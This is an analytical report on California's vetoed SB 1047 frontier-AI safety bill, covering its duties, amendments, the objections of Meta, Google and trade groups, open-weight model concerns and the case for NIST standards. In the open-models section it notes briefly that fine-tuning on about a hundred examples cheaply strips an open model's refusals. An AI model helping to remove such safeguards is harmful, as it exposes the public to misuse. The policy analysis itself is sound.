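# Meta, Google and the tech trade associations against SB 1047, and their case for standards instead of statute

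## What would SB 1047 have required, and who opposed it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. It would have required companies training these models to write and publish a safety plan, and to test the models for catastrophic uses before releasing them. The state's Attorney General could have sued companies that didn't comply. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Meta, Google and many trade associations opposed it. Meta and the largest group of associations said they shared Wiener's aim of safe AI, but the associations wanted to pursue it through federal guidance and voluntary commitments instead.

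Much of that guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but does not regulate companies. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis of the bill, describes as a tool to help organisations manage the risks of AI systems. The framework is voluntary, and NIST cannot punish companies that ignore all or part of it. A statute creates a duty that can be enforced in court. A legislature can also combine the two, as California's did in a clause of SB 1047 that would have required developers to consider NIST's guidance.

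### What the final text required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the main computing threshold.

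The original developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies of the model, modified or not. The definition was untidily drafted and, read literally, omits copies fine-tuned below the 3 × 10^25 threshold for $10 million or less. Other clauses covered those copies anyway, since the developer's testing had to address later modifications of any kind.

All these duties were meant to prevent "critical harms". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted, but not those where the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

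Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse and build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. The developer would also have had to adopt a written safety and security protocol. It had to explain how the company would test whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The company would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full text.

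Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which compares a developer's conduct with what a careful developer would have done. The bill listed factors for a court to weigh, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those used by developers of similarly powerful models.

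Other obligations would have lasted as long as the model stayed in use. Each year from 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). It could not have stopped employees or contractors from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliated against them for doing so. This protection would have covered warnings about a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model.

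The Attorney General would have enforced all this through civil suits. The main fine applied only to violations from 2026 on that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. It could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. Take a model with $100 million of training compute, the bottom of the bill's range:

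- first violation: 10% × $100 million = at most $10 million
- later violation: 30% × $100 million = at most $30 million

For a model with $1 billion of compute, the fines would have been capped at $100 million and $300 million. A missed report that neither harmed nor threatened anyone would not have led to these fines, though the Attorney General could still have sought a court order. The Attorney General could also have sued for damages, punitive damages and legal fees, and the bill left other laws in force. After a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage, a careless developer would probably have feared the damages award more than the fine.

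### How the bill changed, and the "catch-22"

Some of the best-known objections to SB 1047 concern versions that the legislature had replaced by the time it voted. Under the 20 March 2024 version, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a "hazardous capability", or might come close to one, even after other people had modified it. A developer that could make the determination certified it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to adopt safeguards and a safety protocol before training.

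On 26 March the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), writing for a coalition of business associations, objected that no developer could comply with the bill. CalChamber (2024) argued that developers find out what a model can do by training and testing it, but the bill would not let them train it until they had vouched for its safety. The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop the training of frontier models.

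Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee replied that CalChamber had misread the text. The bill required a developer to determine *whether* it could make the safety determination. The staff expected that most developers could not, but those developers could still train their models with safeguards in place and try for the determination again afterwards. The staff were right that the lack of a certificate did not by itself block anyone from training. But CalChamber had a point about the certificate, because a careful developer could hardly swear that a model that did not exist yet would be harmless. The early exemption was therefore of little use to the companies most likely to deserve it.

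Later that spring, the determination became a "limited duty exemption", and the test softened to "reasonable assurance", which the text defined as less than full or practical certainty. Opponents still objected to the timing, which had not changed. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a briefing by Chamber of Progress, a separate tech industry association, objected that companies would be certifying safety before they had begun testing. CalChamber sent its catch-22 passage again with the new term swapped in.

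The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acted on the complaint this time. For a hearing on 18 June, it quoted the passage to explain why the exemption put developers in an impossible position, and its amendments abolished the exemption. CalChamber is unlikely to have wanted this, because the exemption had let developers avoid the bill's other duties. Now every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess risks. The same amendments made outside audits compulsory. They also clarified that the shutdown duty did not cover derivatives outside the developer's control, which answered another of CalChamber's complaints.

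The August amendments made further concessions to the critics. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, summarized them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and the final text matches his summary on the main points. Calvin explains that "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. The amendments also eliminated the Frontier Model Division and moved some of its work to an existing state agency. Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, had asked for that change, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Finally, the amendments removed the penalty of perjury, which had led the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders to claim in a letter that developers could go to jail for failing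 to anticipate misuse of their software. That claim was wrong even before August, because perjury punishes lying, not a failure to anticipate misuse.

| | Version of 20 March 2024 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Test for the developer | Exclude a hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
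| Filing with the state | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models and an existing agency |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Every year from 2026 |
| Basis of the main fine | Development cost, without labour | Cost of training compute |

CalChamber gave these changes little credit. Its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members in late August, conceded that the amendments had touched on perjury and "the timing of training" but urged a no vote. In its 6 September request for a veto, CalChamber (2024) still complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and compared developers to engine makers held "automatically liable" for any dangerous car built around their engine. Neither description fits the bill's requirement of reasonable care. The letter also quoted the bill as requiring cluster operators to predict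 whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model, although the June amendments had changed that word to "train". Other complaints still applied to the final text, such as the coalition's objection from March to September that the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, since a small model can do harm and a large one may be harmless.

### The opponents and the votes

Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, set out the company's position in a five-page letter to Wiener in June 2024. He wrote that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because industry and governments were still working out which tests to use. He also wrote that it placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta had a direct stake in the second point because it released its Llama models for anyone to download and modify. According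 to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, this was the first time the company had publicly opposed state-level AI regulation. Wiener answered that the bill did not cover startups and did not ban open sourcing.

Google also wrote to lawmakers, predicting in a letter quoted by The Markup that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Microsoft sent a letter too. The Markup noted that the three companies said little about the whistleblower protections in their lengthy letters.

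Eight associations signed the coalition's March letter, including TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA). The signatories also included groups with a less obvious interest in frontier AI, such as the Association of National Advertisers. SIIA (2024) published a further letter, dated 8 May, which stated to the Senate Appropriations Committee that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. Fourteen associations signed the later veto request, including TechNet again and the National Venture Capital Association, which was new to the list. An association's signature does not show that each member company agreed, so Meta's and Google's own letters are a safer source for their views.

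Chamber of Progress (2024) had written separately and earlier, telling the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter of 11 March that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". Part of its argument was that the early text went easier on models built from existing ones than on models trained from scratch, which would entrench the companies that already had large models. It also said the bill's catastrophic scenarios had "no basis in reality". In reply, the committee's staff cited a public warning about extinction from AI that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed. Chamber of Progress did welcome CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill was meant to create. In a later joint letter seeking a veto (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*), Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, TechFreedom and others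 complained that amendments had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study.

Some people who worked in the industry disagreed with their employers about the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year and publicly accused it of recklessness, supported the bill, partly for its whistleblower protections. Employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting it, according to a headline in Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*.

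The opponents lost every floor vote, though the margin in the Senate narrowed. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's bill history. The bill went to Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

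## Would the bill have chilled open models and innovation?

The most serious objection to SB 1047 concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The parties usually called them "open source". Meta had the most at stake, since people had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup. Many startups used such models because they could not afford to train their own. Meta and its allies argued that SB 1047 would make companies afraid to release large open models, which would hurt startups even though the bill did not regulate them.

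### From released weights to withheld models

Nobody disputed that once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a comparison of opponents' claims with the bill's text, a determined person could do this to the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The company cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. CalChamber's coalition complained in its May letter, which SIIA published, that the bill's reporting duty would require "monitoring of all downstream uses", and that developers might be liable for uses they could not control.

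CalChamber said in its August floor alert that the original developer would be liable for the result if a third party fine-tuned its model on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons data that the developer had never used. In its engine analogy, the engine maker would likewise be liable even if the engine had no defect. CalChamber thought the person who intended the harm should be liable.

Meta argued, according to The Markup, that developers would be less likely to release their models openly for fear of being held responsible for everything others did with them. In a June letter quoted by the Washington Examiner, Rob Sherman warned that this "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete".

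Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was much blunter, posting on X on 12 July 2024 that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" and "significantly slow down or stop AI innovation" (Fortune, 2024). In another post that month, he called the bill's author an "apocalyptic cult guru", according to Benzinga. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes his forecast that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die."

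### What the final text did about it

The amendments resolved two of these complaints. The shutdown duty ended up covering only copies that the developer controlled. Wiener had always said he intended this, but the critics had some reason to doubt it. As Brookings points out, the June amendments limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but still applied it to "a covered model" without that qualification. The August amendments closed the gap. In the text that the California Legislature passed, the reporting duty also extended only to derivatives under the developer's control, so the developer did not have to track every downloaded copy.

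Responsibility for modified copies was a harder problem. The clearest account of it came from the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who supported the bill. Responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned a covered model only when that person had used 3 × 10^25 operations. Up to that point it stayed with the original developer, which therefore had to answer for a great deal of other people's work:

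- threshold for a covered model: 10^26 operations
- fine-tuning that left the original developer responsible: up to 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30 percent of that threshold

Fine-tuning rarely needs anything like this much. The staff cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, according to which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). OpenAI's own guidance was that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens:

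- 200,000 ÷ 13 trillion = about one part in 65 million

If computing grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the same fraction of a 10^26 training run is about 1.5 × 10^18 operations. That is about 20 million times less than the threshold at which responsibility would have passed from the original developer. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for almost every modification that an ordinary user could afford. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a range.

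A hundred training examples can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, so a developer cannot count on safeguards surviving release. But so few examples are unlikely to teach the model much biology that it did not already know. The danger therefore depends on what the model can do without safeguards, which the developer can test before release.

The legislature never really fixed the threshold. It let the state revise it later, and in August it added the condition that fine-tuning cost at least $10 million. According to Understanding AI's July 2024 analysis, *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, 10^26 operations then cost roughly $100 million. At that rate, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million, already above the new minimum, so the condition would have changed nothing at first. The amended bill was still better than the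 16 May version, under which, as Brookings notes, one company could have altered another's model indefinitely without taking over any liability.

The legislature left the threshold in place but limited what the developer had to answer for. The developer owed reasonable care, and a critical harm counted only if the developer's creation or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. If someone combined the model with other software, the harm counted only if the model had contributed materially to the danger. In CalChamber's weapons example, a court would have asked how much the original model contributed and whether the developer should have foreseen it. CalChamber asked in the floor alert whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead if a developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility" of misuse. Under an ordinary negligence standard it can be, and the bill prohibited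 release only when an *unreasonable* risk remained.

Other clauses would have added to the burden on open developers, though the opponents put little emphasis on them in their letters. One would have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to users in exchange for access to a model, so Meta could not have protected itself through the Llama licence. Another would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative, which is much easier for a company that runs its model on its own servers.

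### How much liability was new?

Supporters replied that developers already faced most of this liability. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener pointed out that California's Civil Code requires everyone to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage. Anybody harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer, while only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047. He argued that the bill would clarify the law by spelling out what reasonable care meant for a frontier model.

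Open release already carried legal risk, but Wiener overstated the point in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) when he called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". The bill's duties would have added to those under other laws. A developer would still have faced lawsuits under existing law, along with enforcement by the Attorney General, fines and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Published protocols and audit reports might also have given private plaintiffs useful evidence, though a developer with a good protocol could have used the same documents in its defence.

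The remaining objection was therefore narrower than LeCun's, but valid. A company that sells access to its model can use filters, watch for misuse and close customers' accounts, but it loses all of these protections if it publishes the weights. The bill applied the same test in both cases, so open developers would have found it much harder to pass with a model that had dangerous abilities. Brookings accepts this point, noting that a jury might well find that releasing such a model without restriction was not reasonable care.

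Whether this counts against the bill depends on how dangerous one expects the models to be. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Understanding AI: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." Understanding AI questioned whether this held for more ordinary risks, and compared large models to trucks, which are useful even though a few people have turned them into bombs. A future open model might help with a $500 million cyberattack but also help defenders prevent many others, and it was unclear whether a court would let Meta count the prevented attacks in its favour. Company lawyers tend to be cautious about such questions. The analysis predates the August amendments, whose "reasonable care" standard gave Meta a better chance of making this argument, but the factors listed in the bill do not include a model's benefits.

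Organizations without Meta's commercial interests shared the concern. A week before the August amendments, Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener jointly with the AI research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They supported the aim of responsible AI but said the bill needed work to avoid harming the open-source community.

The bill posed no immediate threat to the models of 2024, but opponents feared it would affect their successors. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, released that July, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 percent of the bill's threshold.

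LeCun doubted that those successors would be dangerous. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote to Newsom urging him to sign the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow pioneer of neural networks who had left Google the year before, endorsed their letter. According to VentureBeat, LeCun replied on 11 September that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

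This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that the bill would kill open source. If dangerous capabilities were a long way off, careful testing would have found none, and Meta could have published the weights. Wiener wrote in May that frontier models might never develop such capabilities, and that developers would then have few obligations beyond testing. Meta might still have worried that a court would second-guess its tests, but that is a smaller concern than the end of open source. AI has also advanced quickly since 2024, which weakens LeCun's side of the exchange.

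### Regulating uses, and the question of size

Other opponents thought the bill had the wrong target. Chamber of Progress complained in March that the bill regulated developers "instead of addressing problematic users, or even problematic applications". It repeated this objection after the amendments, in a joint letter seeking a veto that NetChoice (2024) also published. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, called it a "fundamental mistake" to regulate a general-purpose technology rather than its applications.

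Holding a model's user responsible, rather than its developer, is sensible for most harms. A bank that uses AI to turn down loans knows more about that use than whoever trained the model, and a fraudster should answer for the fraud. This approach works less well for the harms in SB 1047. Someone planning mass murder is not easily deterred by the threat of a lawsuit and could not pay for the damage. The developer may be the only party able to test a model before it spreads. Part of the bill also concerned models acting with little human oversight, where there might be no malicious user to hold responsible. The joint letter called all these harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. But the bill was about models more powerful than any that existed, so the absence of mass casualties from older models was only weak evidence that the new ones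 would be safe.

The objection to using size as a measure of danger was better founded. The committee's staff conceded that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day cause a critical harm, while one trained with 10^26 might be harmless. Wiener defended the threshold as a way to spare models that developers had already tested and found to lack dangerous abilities. On this view, developers had reason to test a model that crossed the threshold, but it was not necessarily dangerous.

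That answers the complaint that the bill covered harmless models, though their developers would still have had to pay for protocols and audits, but not the complaint that it missed dangerous ones. Understanding AI observed that companies were learning to build smaller models that outperformed their larger predecessors, and that computing kept getting cheaper. Regulators could not lower the $100 million floor, so increasingly capable models might have escaped the bill. CalChamber emphasized this gap, but it is an argument for a broader law. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the coalition's prediction that the bill would damage the whole AI industry, because the same floor excluded most startups.

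The joint letter added that developers could not easily work out the "average market price" of computing, because cloud companies negotiate discounts with large customers. It did not mention that the bill accepted the developer's own reasonable assessment of the cost.

Chamber of Progress's claim that the bill favoured incumbents was strongest in March, when the text set lighter requirements for models built from existing ones. The June amendments reversed this. In the final version, a company training a model from scratch had no duties until it spent more than $100 million, but a company fine-tuning a covered model could become responsible after spending $10 million if it also used enough computing power. The largest developers, including Meta and Google, would have borne most of the cost.

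The bill could still have helped some incumbents indirectly. If Meta had stopped releasing its best models, startups would have had to buy access from companies that kept theirs closed. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at Y Combinator in July 2024 that open-weight models let "more small players" bring their ideas to market, though she was not discussing liability. Wiener usually replied that the bill did not cover startups, which was true but did not address this indirect effect on them.

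### Would developers have left California?

Google warned that the bill would make California one of the "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The CalChamber coalition went further in May, saying that developers were "likely to move their training activities and other operations outside of California". Y Combinator argued that the bill gave developers a "massive incentive" to leave because companies elsewhere would escape it. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Wiener that the bill created unnecessary risks for the state's economy.

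Wiener said Y Combinator's version was wrong about the law. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he told Lofgren that the duties applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. The bill's definition of a developer mentions no location. A company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have had these duties unless it also gave up its customers in California, then the world's fifth-largest economy.

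He also pointed to California's 2018 privacy law. Speaking to startup founders at Y Combinator, he recalled that many people in tech had warned that "everyone was going to leave California" if it passed. "We passed it," he said. "That did not happen." The precedent makes an exodus look unlikely, and the companies that predicted one in 2018 had lost some credibility by 2024. But it doesn't show that SB 1047 would have been harmless, since companies could stay in California and release less. The privacy law governed how companies handled personal data, while SB 1047 could have stopped them from releasing a product at all.

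CalChamber also worried that cloud customers would leave American providers to avoid identifying themselves. Some foreign customers might have, but the checks applied only to customers buying enough computing to train a covered model, and there are few of those.

### Open-weight releases since the veto

Because the bill was vetoed, nobody could test these forecasts directly. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in August 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. At the time, three of the top six open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking he had helped devise. Chinese developers did take the lead, even though the bill failed. American companies such as Airbnb have said they use Chinese open models for their cost and quality.

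Meta became less open too. It released the weights of its first Llama 4 models in April 2025, but did not release those of Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, when it launched in April 2026. Meta's openness had always depended partly on its commercial interests, which can change without any California law. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained in July 2024 that the company had saved billions of dollars by sharing its hardware designs and had benefited from other people's improvements to its software.

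The evidence does not rule out that SB 1047 would have made a difference. A company can stop releasing weights for other reasons, as Meta did, but the bill might have been one more reason, perhaps leading Meta to stop sooner. California had also passed SB 53, a lighter law on frontier models, by 2026, so that year does not show what happens without regulation. The Chinese lead is also hard to interpret. Liability for American developers might have widened it, or might have mattered little compared with differences in price and business strategy.

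## Why did the opponents prefer NIST guidance and federal rules?

Most of SB 1047's organised opponents accepted that someone should write rules for frontier AI. They objected that California was acting too soon and that the job belonged to the federal government. The fullest version of this argument is in the letter that CalChamber's coalition sent on 8 May 2024, which SIIA (2024) published. Combined with the other associations' letters, it runs roughly as follows:

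1. Nobody had agreed on tests for whether a model could cause a catastrophe.
2. Companies with a legal duty to run such tests would have to guess what the law required, and could face penalties if they guessed wrong.
3. NIST was already writing the missing guidance.
4. Rules made in Sacramento would conflict with federal ones.
5. California should therefore wait, at least until NIST had finished.

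The trade associations argued for NIST guidance and federal rules more than the companies did. Meta complained about the missing tests, but the passages of Rob Sherman's letter that the Washington Examiner quoted do not mention NIST. Google's known objections do not express a preference for NIST guidance either. The line from its letter that appeared in The Markup is about California's appeal to AI developers, and Fortune (2024) reported in July that Google and Meta wanted regulation to focus on people who exploit AI systems for harm, not on developers. Google had signed voluntary safety commitments, but that doesn't show that it wanted them in place of a statute.

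### The missing tests

Sherman wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing the bill envisaged. SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association told Newsom in *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill wrongly assumed that "standards exist to measure the risk" of misuse and error, because they thought the science of measurement was still in its infancy. Representative Lofgren had used the same phrase about AI safety in her letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, so this was not only an industry view.

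The opponents were largely right. In 2024 a company could test whether its model answered hard questions about viruses, but it was much harder to work out how much the model would help an amateur make one. No public authority had decided what test result should stop a release.

It is less clear that the lack of an official test was a reason not to legislate. Courts can apply a reasonable care standard without one, by looking at the methods available at the time. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, and procedures that "these developers already claim to implement". If nobody could measure the danger of a powerful model, companies could not be confident that it was safe to release either.

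The opponents had a reasonable worry about hindsight. After a disaster, any test a company had skipped would look like one it obviously should have run. Without an agreed list of tests, the company would have struggled to show that it had done enough.

### What the bill did with NIST's guidance

The spring versions of the bill required a developer to "incorporate all applicable covered guidance" before deciding whether its model qualified for the exemption then in the bill. This guidance included NIST's, that of the planned state division, and industry best practices. CalChamber objected in May that the industry was still trying to define a highly capable model, so nobody could tell what would count as best practice.

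BSA, an association of business software companies whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, similarly complained in June about duties tied to "yet-to-be written guidance" (BSA, 2024). But it also recommended that the bill encourage companies to adopt "effective practices they can undertake now", and if such practices existed, the state could have based requirements on them.

The final text went a long way to meet the complaint by including NIST guidance in the statute, so the two were not entirely alternatives. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, developers "shall consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from the US AI Safety Institute (a body within NIST), NIST itself, a state agency and "other reputable standard-setting organizations". Operators of large computing clusters would have had a similar duty. A developer could therefore have departed from NIST's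 advice for a good reason, and would have had no NIST guidance to consider where NIST had published none. Wiener argued that this let the bill's requirements develop along with the field.

But the clause gave companies little certainty. A developer that followed NIST's guidance exactly could still have lost in court, because the bill had no "safe harbour", a rule that treats compliance with a named standard as compliance with the law. Adding one would have been a natural compromise, but CalChamber's coalition did not ask for it in its May, August or September letters.

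### Conflict with federal rules

The coalition's most specific example of a conflict with federal policy concerned cloud computing. Its May letter said that Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed federal agencies to develop "know your customer" expectations. CalChamber complained that SB 1047 would create "similar but different regulatory standards". It also feared that the planned Frontier Model Division would invent its own tests when NIST and the International Organization for Standardization were already working on methods.

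The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, called the bill's requirements "premature" in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) and said they would "duplicate the federal efforts".

Duplicate rules cost companies money, but companies can obey both sets. Two rules conflict only if obeying one breaks the other, and neither CalChamber nor the U.S. Chamber of Commerce identified such a pair. A developer could have reported its test results to Washington and also published a safety protocol in California. The bill's final text had no Frontier Model Division, and it made an exception where the bill's duties would strictly conflict with a federal contract.

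The opponents' remaining concern was that federal agencies had not finished their work, so California might have committed itself to definitions that the federal government later rejected. This was a fair point, although the legislature could have amended the law if that happened.

### What the federal government asked of developers in 2024

CalChamber insisted in its floor alert of 23 August that "the federal government IS acting". The government was acting, but most of what it had produced was voluntary.

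NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework covered all kinds of AI systems. It recommended that organisations decide who was responsible for AI risks, work out what could go wrong where they used a system, measure those risks and deal with the most important ones. The Assembly committee's staff quoted passages that describe its purpose as getting teams to "think more critically" about a system's context and effects. The framework did not specify how dangerous a frontier model could be before a company should withhold it.

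The AI Safety Institute's draft guidance of July 2024, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was much closer to the subject of SB 1047. It recommended that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect its weights from theft, test for dangerous capabilities, manage the risks before release and disclose how they had done so. These practices overlapped heavily with the bill's requirements, but the guidance was only a draft, and the final version would also have been voluntary.

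CalChamber described the institute's work as "draft guidance" in August. Two weeks later, in its request for a veto, CalChamber (2024) called it "the safety standards that were just released". CalChamber took the draft as evidence that California could leave the matter to Washington, whereas Wiener had cited it in his reply to Lofgren to show that there was already enough guidance for a law to refer to.

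Executive Order 14110 was the one federal measure with legal force. Companies developing a foundation model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health had to notify the government when training it and share the results of their red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order's main computing threshold was 10^26 operations, the same as SB 1047's. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law with criminal penalties for companies that wilfully refuse to comply.

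However, the order required only disclosure. A company had to report alarming test results but could still release the model, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable. A later president could also revoke the order without Congress's approval.

In the White House voluntary commitments of July 2023, seven companies, including Google and Meta, promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to protect the weights, and to publish information about the models' abilities and limits. In May 2024 Google and Meta also joined a larger group of companies at a summit in Seoul, promising to define an intolerable level of risk and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Breaking these promises might have embarrassed a company, but there was no legal penalty.

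Wiener cited these commitments in response to the claim that the tests did not exist. He told Lofgren that the bill's central purpose was to make the largest companies perform evaluations they had "repeatedly committed to perform". This was awkward for Meta, which had promised to test for severe risks while complaining that there were no benchmarks for them. Meta could reasonably have answered that promising to do its best with immature methods is different from facing a lawsuit over them, although the bill required only reasonable care in using them.

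### CalChamber's offers to support something later

CalChamber left open the possibility of a later state law. In May the coalition wrote that it would make "far more sense" to let NIST finish, after which "safety and security protocols tied to those safety standards could be considered". It gave no date and did not explain how anyone would know that NIST had finished. Since standards bodies revise their work continually, the condition could have postponed a law indefinitely.

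In its September letter to Newsom, CalChamber wrote, "We would even support doing something similar in California," through an executive order or a bill the next year, perhaps building on the AI Safety Institute's standards. "Something similar" referred to Newsom's and Biden's executive orders and the voluntary commitments. CalChamber was not offering to support a duty to test models, enforced by the Attorney General.

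After the veto, CalChamber (2024) said it expected more work on new standards in 2025. In January 2025, it narrowed its offer in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025). It was now open to "reasonable safety frameworks that do not regulate the AI systems or models themselves", or to voluntary commitments set out in an order or a bill. But it also suggested "requiring certain best practices", which left some room for legal duties. It is hard to tell whether a requirement to test a frontier model before release would count as an acceptable best practice or as regulating the model, and CalChamber did not say.

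BSA called existing technical standards for AI "nascent" and argued more directly that their development should remain voluntary, market-driven and based on consensus. On that view, NIST might finish its work without creating any binding duty.

Newsom accepted part of the argument. In his veto message, which CalChamber reprinted, he cited the AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of evidence-based guidance. But he disagreed with the view that California had no role, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

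### Why Wiener did not want to wait

Wiener thought the opponents' condition would never be met. He told Lofgren that if legislators insisted on waiting for completely clear standards, they would "never enact any legislation at all". AI was changing quickly, so new models would keep raising questions about how to test them. A law could also have encouraged companies to develop better tests, since they would have needed evidence of reasonable care.

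He did not trust voluntary promises to last either. According to The Markup, he argued in legislative hearings that nobody knew who would run the AI companies in one year or five, or what pressure for profits they would face. Even if the current executives were sincere, a new chief executive could drop a predecessor's promise, and a company that kept its own might lose business to one that didn't.

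Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, also expected little from Congress. He told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, it had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". He told startup founders that he had no confidence the federal government would regulate AI. The Republican Party had also promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order, the only binding part of the federal approach.

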